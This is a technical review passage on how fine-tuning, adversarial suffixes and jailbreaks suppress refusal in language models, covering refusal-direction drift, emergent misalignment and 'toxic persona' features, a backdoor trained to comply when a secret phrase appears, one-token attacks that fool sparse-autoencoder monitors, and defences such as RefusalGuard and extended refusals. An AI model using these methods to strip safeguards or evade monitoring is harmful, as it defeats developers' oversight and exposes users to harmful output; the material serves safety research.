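Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples gave the model a new identity that follows every instruction. The researchers invoked this identity in the test, although invoking it had not worked on the original models. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that people use to make models more helpful, so the loss of refusal with these datasets was unintended.

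Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Their tests measured only behaviour, but later studies examined the activations.

### How harmless examples can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make a target answer to each prompt more probable, which lowers the loss. Consider one matrix W that adds an output Wz to the residual stream for an input z. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, meaning the rates at which the loss would rise if each number in the output rose. The gradient with respect to W is then gzᵀ, and a training step with learning rate η changes W by

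ΔW = −η g zᵀ

The step also affects every other prompt. If a harmful request produces the input z′, its output changes by ΔWz′ = −η(z·z′)g, and the component of that output along the refusal direction r changes by

−η (z·z′)(g·r)

Refusal weakens if both products are positive. The product g·r is positive if a smaller refusal component would make the target answer more probable. This can happen even with a helpful answer to a harmless question, as long as the model has some tendency to decline. The product z·z′ is positive if the model has partly similar representations of the two prompts at that layer, which is likely when both use the same chat format. Neither condition requires the training example to concern harm or refusal.

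In the three-number example, harmful requests averaged 5 more along r than harmless ones. If each step lowered the component by 1, five steps would bring the average harmful request to where the average harmless one started. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five steps. Real training changes many matrices at once, and the gradient shrinks as the model learns the answers, so the calculation shows only how the damage can begin.

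The factual edit by Meng and colleagues has the same form, but they chose it to have little effect on other inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no step to limit those effects.

If this account is right, the most damaging harmless examples should be those the model tends to refuse, because they make g·r largest. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found this in three models. Training on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers, substantially weakened their refusal of harmful requests. This happened only if the initial tendency to refuse was strong enough and no superficial cue set the training examples apart. With such a cue, a model could learn an exception for those examples alone, which would keep z·z′ small for everything else. A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal would naturally train on harmless requests that the model tends to refuse.

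The other factor, similarity between prompts, also has some support. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in partly the same directions. The more the two sets of activations overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similar their shifts were.

Choosing fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflict less with safety can reduce how much refusal a model loses, but it does not prevent the loss. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients do most of the harm, as some researchers had suspected. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca. With random examples, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 76%. With the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety,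 it rose to 53% or 67%, depending on how they measured conflict. In one of six such comparisons, across three versions of the model, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones.

### How refusal drifts during training

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the refusal direction at intervals during ordinary instruction training of three models. The direction drifted in all three, fastest early in training.

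Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured the change in more detail. They started from the refusal cones described by Wollschläger and colleagues, and tracked four quantities in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Alignment is the cosine similarity between the activation for a harmful request and the part of it that lies within the original cone's dimensions.
- Strength is the length of that part, relative to its length before training.
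- Cone drift compares the original cone with one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. It is 0 if they span the same dimensions and 1 if they are perpendicular.
- Interference is the length of the part of a training update that lies within the cone's dimensions, divided by the length of the whole update.

| Measure | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
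| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Strength | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The interference is much greater than chance overlap would produce. A random update in 4,096 dimensions would typically have only √(4/4096), or about 0.03, of its length inside a four-dimensional cone.

Before fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests were spread almost evenly over the cone's four directions. Afterwards, one direction carried 46% of the total. Fine-tuning had weakened refusal and also made it more dependent on a single direction, which Asif and Amiri regard as more brittle.

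Their defence, RefusalGuard, leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its activations instead. If an edit changes an activation by δ, and P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector within the refusal dimensions, training minimises

task loss + λ × average of |Pδ|²

The method doesn't penalize edits outside the refusal dimensions, so the model can still learn the task through them. The number λ sets how strongly the method protects refusal.

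In one test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples with LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Its attack success rate on JailbreakBench reached 75.0%, compared with 1.8% when they used RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard also helped when the training data were harmless (all figures in percent):

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
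|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 39.0 | 4.2 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Medical questions | 38.0 | 4.5 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| General instructions | 39.5 | 5.0 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

RefusalGuard reduced accuracy by about two points here. The reduction was larger after training on the harmful examples, when the model scored 67.0% on GSM8K with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA.

After the harmful training with RefusalGuard, Llama refused 99% of requests on one benchmark, yet 21% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harmfulness. It is hard to see how both figures can be right. The alignment score of 0.91 is also surprisingly high, since by definition it means that 0.91², or 83%, of an activation's squared length lies in just a few dimensions. The "refusal" cone may therefore contain much that is unrelated to refusal. Penalising changes in a random subspace of the same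 size would help to show whether protecting refusal in particular makes the difference, but the ablations vary only the cone's size, the layer and λ.

### Is refusal erased or outweighed?

Fine-tuning could also leave the refusal signal in place and strengthen a competing one. Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of a fine-tuned Llama directly into scores for the next word. The scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

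The ease of restoring refusal supports the same conclusion. Making the fine-tuned model begin its answers with an apology cut attack success from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama and from 86% to 35% in another. Ten examples of refusal were enough to reverse the effect of 100 harmless examples. A model could hardly relearn what counts as harmful from ten examples, so most of that knowledge had probably survived the fine-tuning.

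Guo and colleagues place the damage in the last layers. A better clue than their copying experiment is that, after fine-tuning, the probability of refusing was 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights in part of the last layer, while the corresponding figure for answering science questions was 1.2. In the copying experiment, moving the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusal. But the model computes its next word from that activation alone, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the change had begun.

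This account is compatible with the drift Asif and Amiri measured. In their experiment, about two thirds of the refusal signal's strength remained after ordinary training, which may be too little to outweigh a stronger tendency to comply.

How much else changes depends on the training method. The next table shows Guo and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B with harmless examples from Alpaca, in percent:

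| Training | Attack success rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Training all the weights on 5,000 examples left the model scoring close to chance on MMLU, so it had damaged much more than refusal. Training with LoRA on the same examples preserved nearly all of the model's general ability but still removed much of its refusal, so general damage cannot explain every loss of refusal. Additional safety training beforehand gave little protection. Two versions of Llama had reached an attack success rate of 0%, but training all their weights on 100 harmless examples raised it to 60% and 86%.

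### Attacks and accidents

The gradient doesn't depend on why someone supplied the data, but an attacker can choose the most damaging examples and try to hide the result.

Screening the data catches some attacks at best. OpenAI's checks in 2023 did not stop Qi and colleagues from training on 100 plainly harmful examples. When they screened the data themselves, GPT-4 flagged all 100, but neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged the obedience examples.

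An attacker can also evade tests of the finished model. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% with it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such backdoors from a general drift in safety behaviour. A routine safety test can detect drift, but it will usually miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the phrase.

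In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data still weakened the safety of newer models trained to follow instructions, although how well the attacks worked depended heavily on the model and did not improve steadily with its size.

RefusalGuard mainly addresses accidents during fine-tuning. A fine-tuning service could apply its penalty to every customer's training run, including an attacker's, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the penalty.

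### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment goes further than a loss of refusal because the model volunteers harmful ideas. For instance, GPT-4o suggested crimes when asked how to earn money quickly, after it had been trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two failures as distinct and says it is still contested why the training has such a broad effect.

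The size of the effect varies greatly. Dickson (2025), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before. Fine-tuning on bad medical or legal advice often has a much stronger effect.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adopts the view that the training erodes the model's existing alignment rather than teaching it new behaviour. But erosion of refusal cannot be the whole explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

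### A feature for a toxic persona

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations to find out what fine-tuning changes inside the model. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

A feature that becomes more active during training may be unrelated to misalignment. The researchers therefore steered with each of the top 1,000 features. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when raised and made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned when lowered. They limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

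The strongest of the ten features they selected, which they named "toxic persona," responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play one. Raising it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Activating a malicious or sarcastic character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character. The character also influences answers on other subjects, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

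The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It could also give an early warning, because the feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But the researchers had chosen the feature because it distinguished models of this kind, so the separation does not show how well the feature would detect a new form of misalignment.

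The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice suppressed the broad misalignment without undoing all of the original training.

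*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found no internal signal that consistently predicted the onset of misalignment.

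### The same features in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared each with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. This cancels out changes caused only by the subject matter. In the models trained on harmful advice, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation were stronger, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity were weaker.

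They then steered the well-behaved copies with 126 of these features, one at a time, and 25 caused misalignment. The table compares the strongest feature in each model with the most harmful of the three datasets. The figures are the percentages of answers that were both misaligned and coherent:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Steering with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 35.0 |
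| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7 | 16.3 |

In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 features picked at random from those that had changed most. These caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features.

Steering could also reverse the effect. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, weakening one of the harmful features brought the rate close to 1% for all three kinds of advice.

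To find out where the harmful features come from, Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most strongly. They found many stories about villains and domination, along with sarcastic opinion pieces. If raising such a feature is enough to cause emergent misalignment, training on these documents should also cause it.

Training on the top 1,000 documents for a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers but kept the human wording. After training on these, at most 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached about 10%, with less than 10% incoherence. Those inspired by random documents had a weaker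 effect, so the content mattered as well as the form.

One interpretation is that the model learned the villain character during its original training, and that fine-tuning links this character to the assistant's role when the examples show the assistant giving villainous advice, but not when they are stories about a villain. The experiment cannot show whether the question-and-answer style or some other property of machine-written text makes the difference.

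### Does training work through the feature that controls the behaviour?

The steering experiments show that the toxic persona feature can control misaligned behaviour, but fine-tuning may cause misalignment by some means other than raising that feature.

Suppose a toy model misbehaves when two features, a and b, add up to more than 3. Both start at 1, and fine-tuning raises each to 1.8, for a total of 3.6. Steering a up by 1.5 in the original model causes misbehaviour, and steering it down by 1 in the fine-tuned model stops it. We might therefore conclude that a alone is responsible, although b contributed just as much. If we hold a at 1 during fine-tuning, the total is only 2.8 and the model behaves well. But if further training raises b to 2.1, the total reaches 3.1 and the misbehaviour returns.

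Something similar happens in a real model. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a small set of SAE features that control misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, and penalised any shift of these features in the harmful direction during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of harmful training data, while the model still learned the narrow task almost as well as without the penalty. These features must therefore be an important part of how fine-tuning normally causes misalignment. With prolonged training, however, misalignment returned despite the penalty, and the evidence suggested that it now came through other features or layers.

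The results from the four open-weight models are also evidence against fine-tuning causing misalignment by a single route. The features that rose most during training did not have the strongest effects in steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably reverse it. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour that fine-tuning caused. For example, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not false statements, which a sarcasm feature could produce.

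A wider intervention can block the effect completely, but it can also block other learning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, derived a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The directions came from differences in the model's activations when it read identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

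Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Changes to other parts of the weights must have been enough to move the activations along the persona directions. Editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment either. In one case, about 97% of the signal returned inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

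The directions that carry misalignment may also depend on the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) computed a misalignment direction for each of several datasets and found them too dissimilar to represent one general "evilness" vector. Earlier work on other datasets found cosine similarities of around 0.8 between such directions, so some kinds of training may share a direction that others do not.

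The search methods also favour a short list of features. Vetter and colleagues found that 7–27% of SAE features changed during fine-tuning, but a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. They tested only about 30 features per model, chosen partly because their labels sounded relevant to misalignment. Their method also compares the strengths of features already in the SAE, so it would miss any new feature that formed during fine-tuning.

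## Can inputs alone suppress these features, and does sparsity make that easier?

An attacker who can only send text can't ablate the refusal direction, but a suitable input could still lower the component along it.

### How a suffix blocks the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues studied this with an adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request to prevent a refusal. Such strings usually come from automated searches and look like nonsense. The researchers ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions, presenting each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first word of its answer.

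The similarity was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix reduced it almost to the level of harmless instructions. The added length alone therefore does not explain the drop.

Attention heads have to carry information about the harmful words from earlier in the prompt to the last token. A head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the prompt means less for the rest. Suppose the tokens of a harmful instruction supply 7 units along r and those of a suffix supply none. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the instruction writes 6.3 units at the last token. If the suffix reduces that share to 20%, the head writes 1.4. In the earlier three-number example, a shift of this size would make an average harmful request look harmless.

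Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that normally wrote most strongly along the refusal direction, r. With the adversarial suffix, these heads attended less to the instruction and more to the suffix, and their output along r fell sharply.

The analysis covers one small model and one suffix and doesn't establish that the change in attention caused the jailbreak. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) provides causal evidence. Most of the failed attacks succeeded when the researchers copied in attention outputs from successful attacks, only at the tokens just before the answer.

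A model may still represent a request as harmful despite an adversarial suffix. Arditi and colleagues note that such suffixes hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness in earlier work by Zou and colleagues. That would fit the evidence for separate harm and refusal directions. The model could represent the harm at the instruction while too little of that signal reaches the position where the answer begins.

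### Six kinds of jailbreak and a restoration test

Many jailbreaks look nothing like these suffixes. Some use handwritten role-play templates, and others disguise the request or reword it as a persuasive appeal. Coalson and Hong found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tested lowered the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations for harmful requests, by up to 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked drop under jailbreak prompts.

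Cosine similarity can fall without the refusal component getting smaller. The activation (3, 1, 2) has a component of 2.6 along r, a length of 3.74 and a cosine similarity of 0.69. If a long prompt adds 5 units perpendicular to both r and this activation, the length grows to 6.24 and the similarity falls to 0.42, but the component is still 2.6. The lower similarity may still matter, because transformers usually rescale an activation before passing it to a layer.

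Suppressing these features also doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak. The persuasive rewording was one of the six kinds of jailbreak, yet it produced harmful answers to fewer than 8% of requests in each of five models without added defences. Either it suppressed the features too weakly to prevent most refusals, or the rewording often lost the harmful part of the request.

Coalson and Hong tested whether suppression causes attacks to succeed, using a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. One attack reduced activation along this model's refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answers lowered the success rate to 0%, while using a random vector of the same length instead lowered it only to 80%.

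The random vector matters because a jailbreak may depend on a pattern of activations that almost any disturbance would break. Kwon saw this happen with the attack on the start of the answer. Replacing the activation there with the average for harmful requests restored refusal in every case, but so did replacing it with the average for harmless requests, so the first result doesn't prove that the attack works by removing a harm signal. In a more careful test, Kwon added only the harm direction and compared it with random vectors of equal length. The harm direction restored more refusals, but the random vectors produced a third to a half of its effect. In Coalson and Hong's test, the random vector accounted for only 2 of the 82 points.

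Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so a success rate of 0% could come from a model that now refuses everything. Kwon checked for this and found that the harm direction made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests in one setting and none in another, compared with 3% and 4% for random vectors.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses a form of restoration that should avoid the problem. It compares the unsafe model with the original, safe one on the same prompt and moves the activation x towards the original activation x₀ along r only:

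x′ = x + λ(x₀·r − x·r)r

With λ = 1, the component returns to exactly the value it has in the safe model. For a harmful request, this might mean raising it from 0.3 to 2.6. The correction would add little for a harmless request, because x₀·r is already low.

### Changing the reading of a sparse autoencoder

Editing the input text can also change which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in an activation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much changing or adding a single token could alter the features found in texts of 5 to 30 tokens. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3 8B, with four collections of text that included harmful requests, news headlines and sentences expressing an opinion.

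Their four scenarios combine two goals with two targets. The attacker tries to move the SAE's activations either away from those of the original text or toward those of an unrelated text. The target is either the whole set of active features or one chosen feature.

For whole sets of features, the researchers measured overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. One token was enough to reduce a text's overlap with its original version to about 20–30%. Overlap with an unrelated text usually started below 30%, and one token could nearly double it. The attacks could also switch more than 60% of the individual features the researchers chose on or off as intended, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They could also switch off features with clear, consistent meanings.

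The only attempts that consistently failed were those to switch on the features least active for the original text. Li and colleagues think most of these were dead features, which no input activates. This is plausible because dead features are common in SAEs.

Even without an attacker, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap by roughly 30%, though it never switched any of the chosen individual features. A single strong feature therefore gives a more stable reading than the full list, which probably includes many weak features close to the point where they switch off. The texts were also short. One unrelated token makes up a tenth of a ten-token text, so some of the change in the reading may reflect a real change in meaning.

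The attacks changed the SAE's feature activations much more than they changed what linear probes could detect in the model's own activations. Li and colleagues trained each probe to detect a broad property of a text, such as whether it was a harmful request. After the attacks, the probes missed harmful requests at most 2.3 percentage points more often, and the miss rate rose by no more than 4.5 points for any property.

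This is a problem for monitoring a model through SAE features, because a user could write a harmful request so that the "harm" feature stays off, although the model still represents the request as harmful. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for oversight without a way to filter out the unstable part. The probes look like a better choice, but the attacks targeted the SAE, and attacks that targeted a probe might also succeed.

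The SAE is a tool for observing the model, so switching one of its features needn't change what the model does. These results therefore don't show that the same small edits would stop a refusal.

### The argument that sparsity makes models fragile

The claim that sparsity causes fragility rests on the interference between features in superposition. Suppose an activation contains the refusal feature at strength a, along with other features at strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, in directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The reading along the refusal direction is then

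r·x = a + a₁(r·v₁) + a₂(r·v₂) + …

Everything after *a* is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the interference stays small on ordinary inputs because most of the other features' strengths are zero. An attacker can look for an input that activates features in combinations that ordinary data never produce.

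Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 0.5, and each overlaps with the refusal direction by either 0.05 or −0.05, so each adds or subtracts 0.025. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √100 × 0.025 = 0.25 in magnitude. If an attacker instead activates 100 features that all overlap negatively, the sum is −2.5, which would lower a reading of 2.6 to 0.1 even if none of those features is related to refusal.

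Experiments with small networks support the argument. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on adversarial inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition.

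Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers to test what happens without overlap. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. None of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes perpendicular. With fewer dimensions, the classes overlapped, and an optimiser found attacks that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

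Shared geometry also explained why an attack on one network could work on another. When the features in the training data were uncorrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% transferred.

Image classifiers provide less direct evidence. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack on one classifier raised the number of active SAE features near its output from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker attack raised it by only 2%. They couldn't vary superposition in the real classifier, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

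In these experiments, sparsity causes fragility only indirectly. When features are rarely active, a network can represent more of them in overlapping directions, and attackers can exploit the overlap. If the directions and the number of features stay the same, having fewer features active at once reduces interference. The arrangement of the features also matters, since Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. None of the experiments tested refusal in a language model.

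### Evidence that sparsity can protect

A different kind of sparsity can make a classifier provably harder to fool. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compressed images into fewer numbers before classifying them. Each number could depend on every pixel in the ordinary version, but on only a few in the sparse version.

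If the classifier is linear, its score is w·x + b, where w combines the compression and the classifier's own weights. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. If an attacker can change every pixel by at most ε, the score moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

ε < margin / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where the margin is the distance of the score from the point at which the answer flips. The right-hand side is called the certified radius.

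With a margin of 1 and weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on four pixels, the radius is 0.5. With weights of (1, 0, 0, 0), which have the same Euclidean length, the radius is 1, so the sparse classifier tolerates changes twice as large. In experiments on handwritten digits and a two-class photo task, classifiers with sparse compression also lost accuracy more slowly under attack, even when a small non-linear network followed the compression.

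But the advantage depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can change only one pixel, by up to 1.2, the dense classifier's score moves by at most 0.6, and its answer doesn't change. The sparse classifier's score moves by 1.2 if the attacker picks the pixel it relies on, and its answer flips. Relying on few inputs protects a classifier against many small changes but leaves it vulnerable to a large change in one of those inputs. Text attacks replace whole tokens, so we can infer little about them from a guarantee that covers tiny changes to every pixel.

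The most relevant evidence comes from Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They inserted an SAE at one layer of language models, so that later layers received the SAE's reconstruction of the activation instead of the original. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one automated suffix attack and from 19% to 10% for another. The paper is unclear about whether these attacks were optimised against the model with the SAE or carried over from the model without it. The results would be more impressive if the attacks were optimised with the SAE in place, because the attacker would already have adapted to the defence.

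The effect of sparsity is clearest for attacks carried over from Gemma 2 9B to the same model with an SAE. The table gives their success rate by the number of SAE features that were typically active:

| Active features | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No SAE | 77.3% |
| 310 | 21.2% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 11 | 0.9% |

Even the least sparse SAE stopped most of the attacks, and sparser ones stopped nearly all. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar trend, but only from 0.5% to 2.3%, a difference of about four requests. Attacks also transferred less between models when both had an SAE: the median success rate of the first attack fell from 8.75% to 2.65%.

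Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck. Suffixes found on different models shared four times as many active features with each other as with random text, and an SAE that keeps few features may discard some that an attack needs. However, a very sparse SAE also reconstructs the activation less accurately, and any other error of the same size might disrupt a finely tuned suffix just as much. The table alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

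With the SAE at an early layer, Gemma gave harmful answers to 12.2% of harmful requests that contained no attack. With the SAE at a late layer, Llama did so for 23.9%. The SAE's rebuilding error must have removed part of what the models needed to refuse. Late layers also gave much weaker protection in Gemma, where 51.4% of the carried-over attacks still worked. Intermediate layers offered a better balance.

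The benefit was less certain for ready-made jailbreak prompts, which don't depend on a search through the model's internals. According to one automated judge, the average success rate fell from 23% to 16%. According to another, it fell from 45% to 41%, which is within the margin of error.

SAE features are easy to manipulate, yet passing activations through an SAE hinders attacks. Both can be true because the attackers have different tasks. Li and colleagues' attacker only needs to change which features are active, and many changes will do. An attacker who wants a harmful answer has to produce a particular effect in the later layers, using only what the SAE lets through.

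### Sparse codes and single points of failure

If the signals behind refusal are independent, refusal can continue when one of them disappears, so a sparse code is not in itself a single point of failure.

Redundant features are less likely to fail independently under a text attack than under ablation. Suppose a model has three perpendicular refusal features, each sufficient to cause a refusal, and all three get their information about the request from the same attention heads. Ablating one direction leaves the other two intact. But if a suffix cuts those heads' attention to the instruction from 90% to 20%, as in the earlier example, all three signals fall by 78%. Separate directions protect against such an attack only if at least one of them gets its information by a route that the text doesn't disrupt.

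## Can a model be trained to keep refusing when a direction is removed?

Most undefended chat models stop refusing when they lose part of their refusal mechanism. Coalson and Hong call this fail-open, a term from engineering. An electric lock that stays shut when the power goes out is fail-closed. A fail-closed model would likewise keep refusing after losing part of its refusal mechanism, because it has other features that can each sustain refusal alone.

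Several groups have trained models to keep refusing after the refusal direction is removed, and most report large gains. But a model can keep refusing in these tests without being fail-closed. The attacker may have removed a direction only partly aligned with the one refusal depends on, which can leave most of the signal in place even if the behaviour is compact. Training may also tie refusal so closely to the model's other abilities that removing the refusal direction ruins the answers, so an attacker would gain little even though refusal might still depend on that one direction.

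### Longer refusals

The simplest method changes only the wording of refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) observed that ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, and suspected that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. ("Abliteration" is a common name for editing the refusal direction out of a model's weights.)

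They therefore had GPT-4o write longer refusals of 4,289 harmful requests. Each extended refusal has a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical explanation. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and helpful answers.

They then attacked each fine-tuned model afresh. They computed candidate directions from the model's own activations, edited out one at a time, and kept the edit that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the edit, and how the edit affected the fine-tuned models' MMLU accuracy, all in percent:

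| Model | Refusal, original model | Refusal, after extended-refusal training | MMLU, after extended-refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The edit lowered refusal rates by about 80 percentage points in the original models and by less than 10 in the fine-tuned models. A second automated judge measured refusal rates of 89–95% in the edited fine-tuned models.

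In two of the three fine-tuned models, the edit also lowered MMLU by about five points, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 points in the original models. It also made 11% of the fine-tuned Llama-2's answers incoherent. Refusal had apparently become more entangled with general ability in these models. But Qwen2.5-3B lost almost no ability and still refused 91% of the questions, so entanglement can't fully explain why the models kept refusing.

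### Did longer refusals create a backup?

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the direction shrank this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13% in the fine-tuned version, so the direction accounted for less of the difference between the two kinds of prompt in the fine-tuned model.

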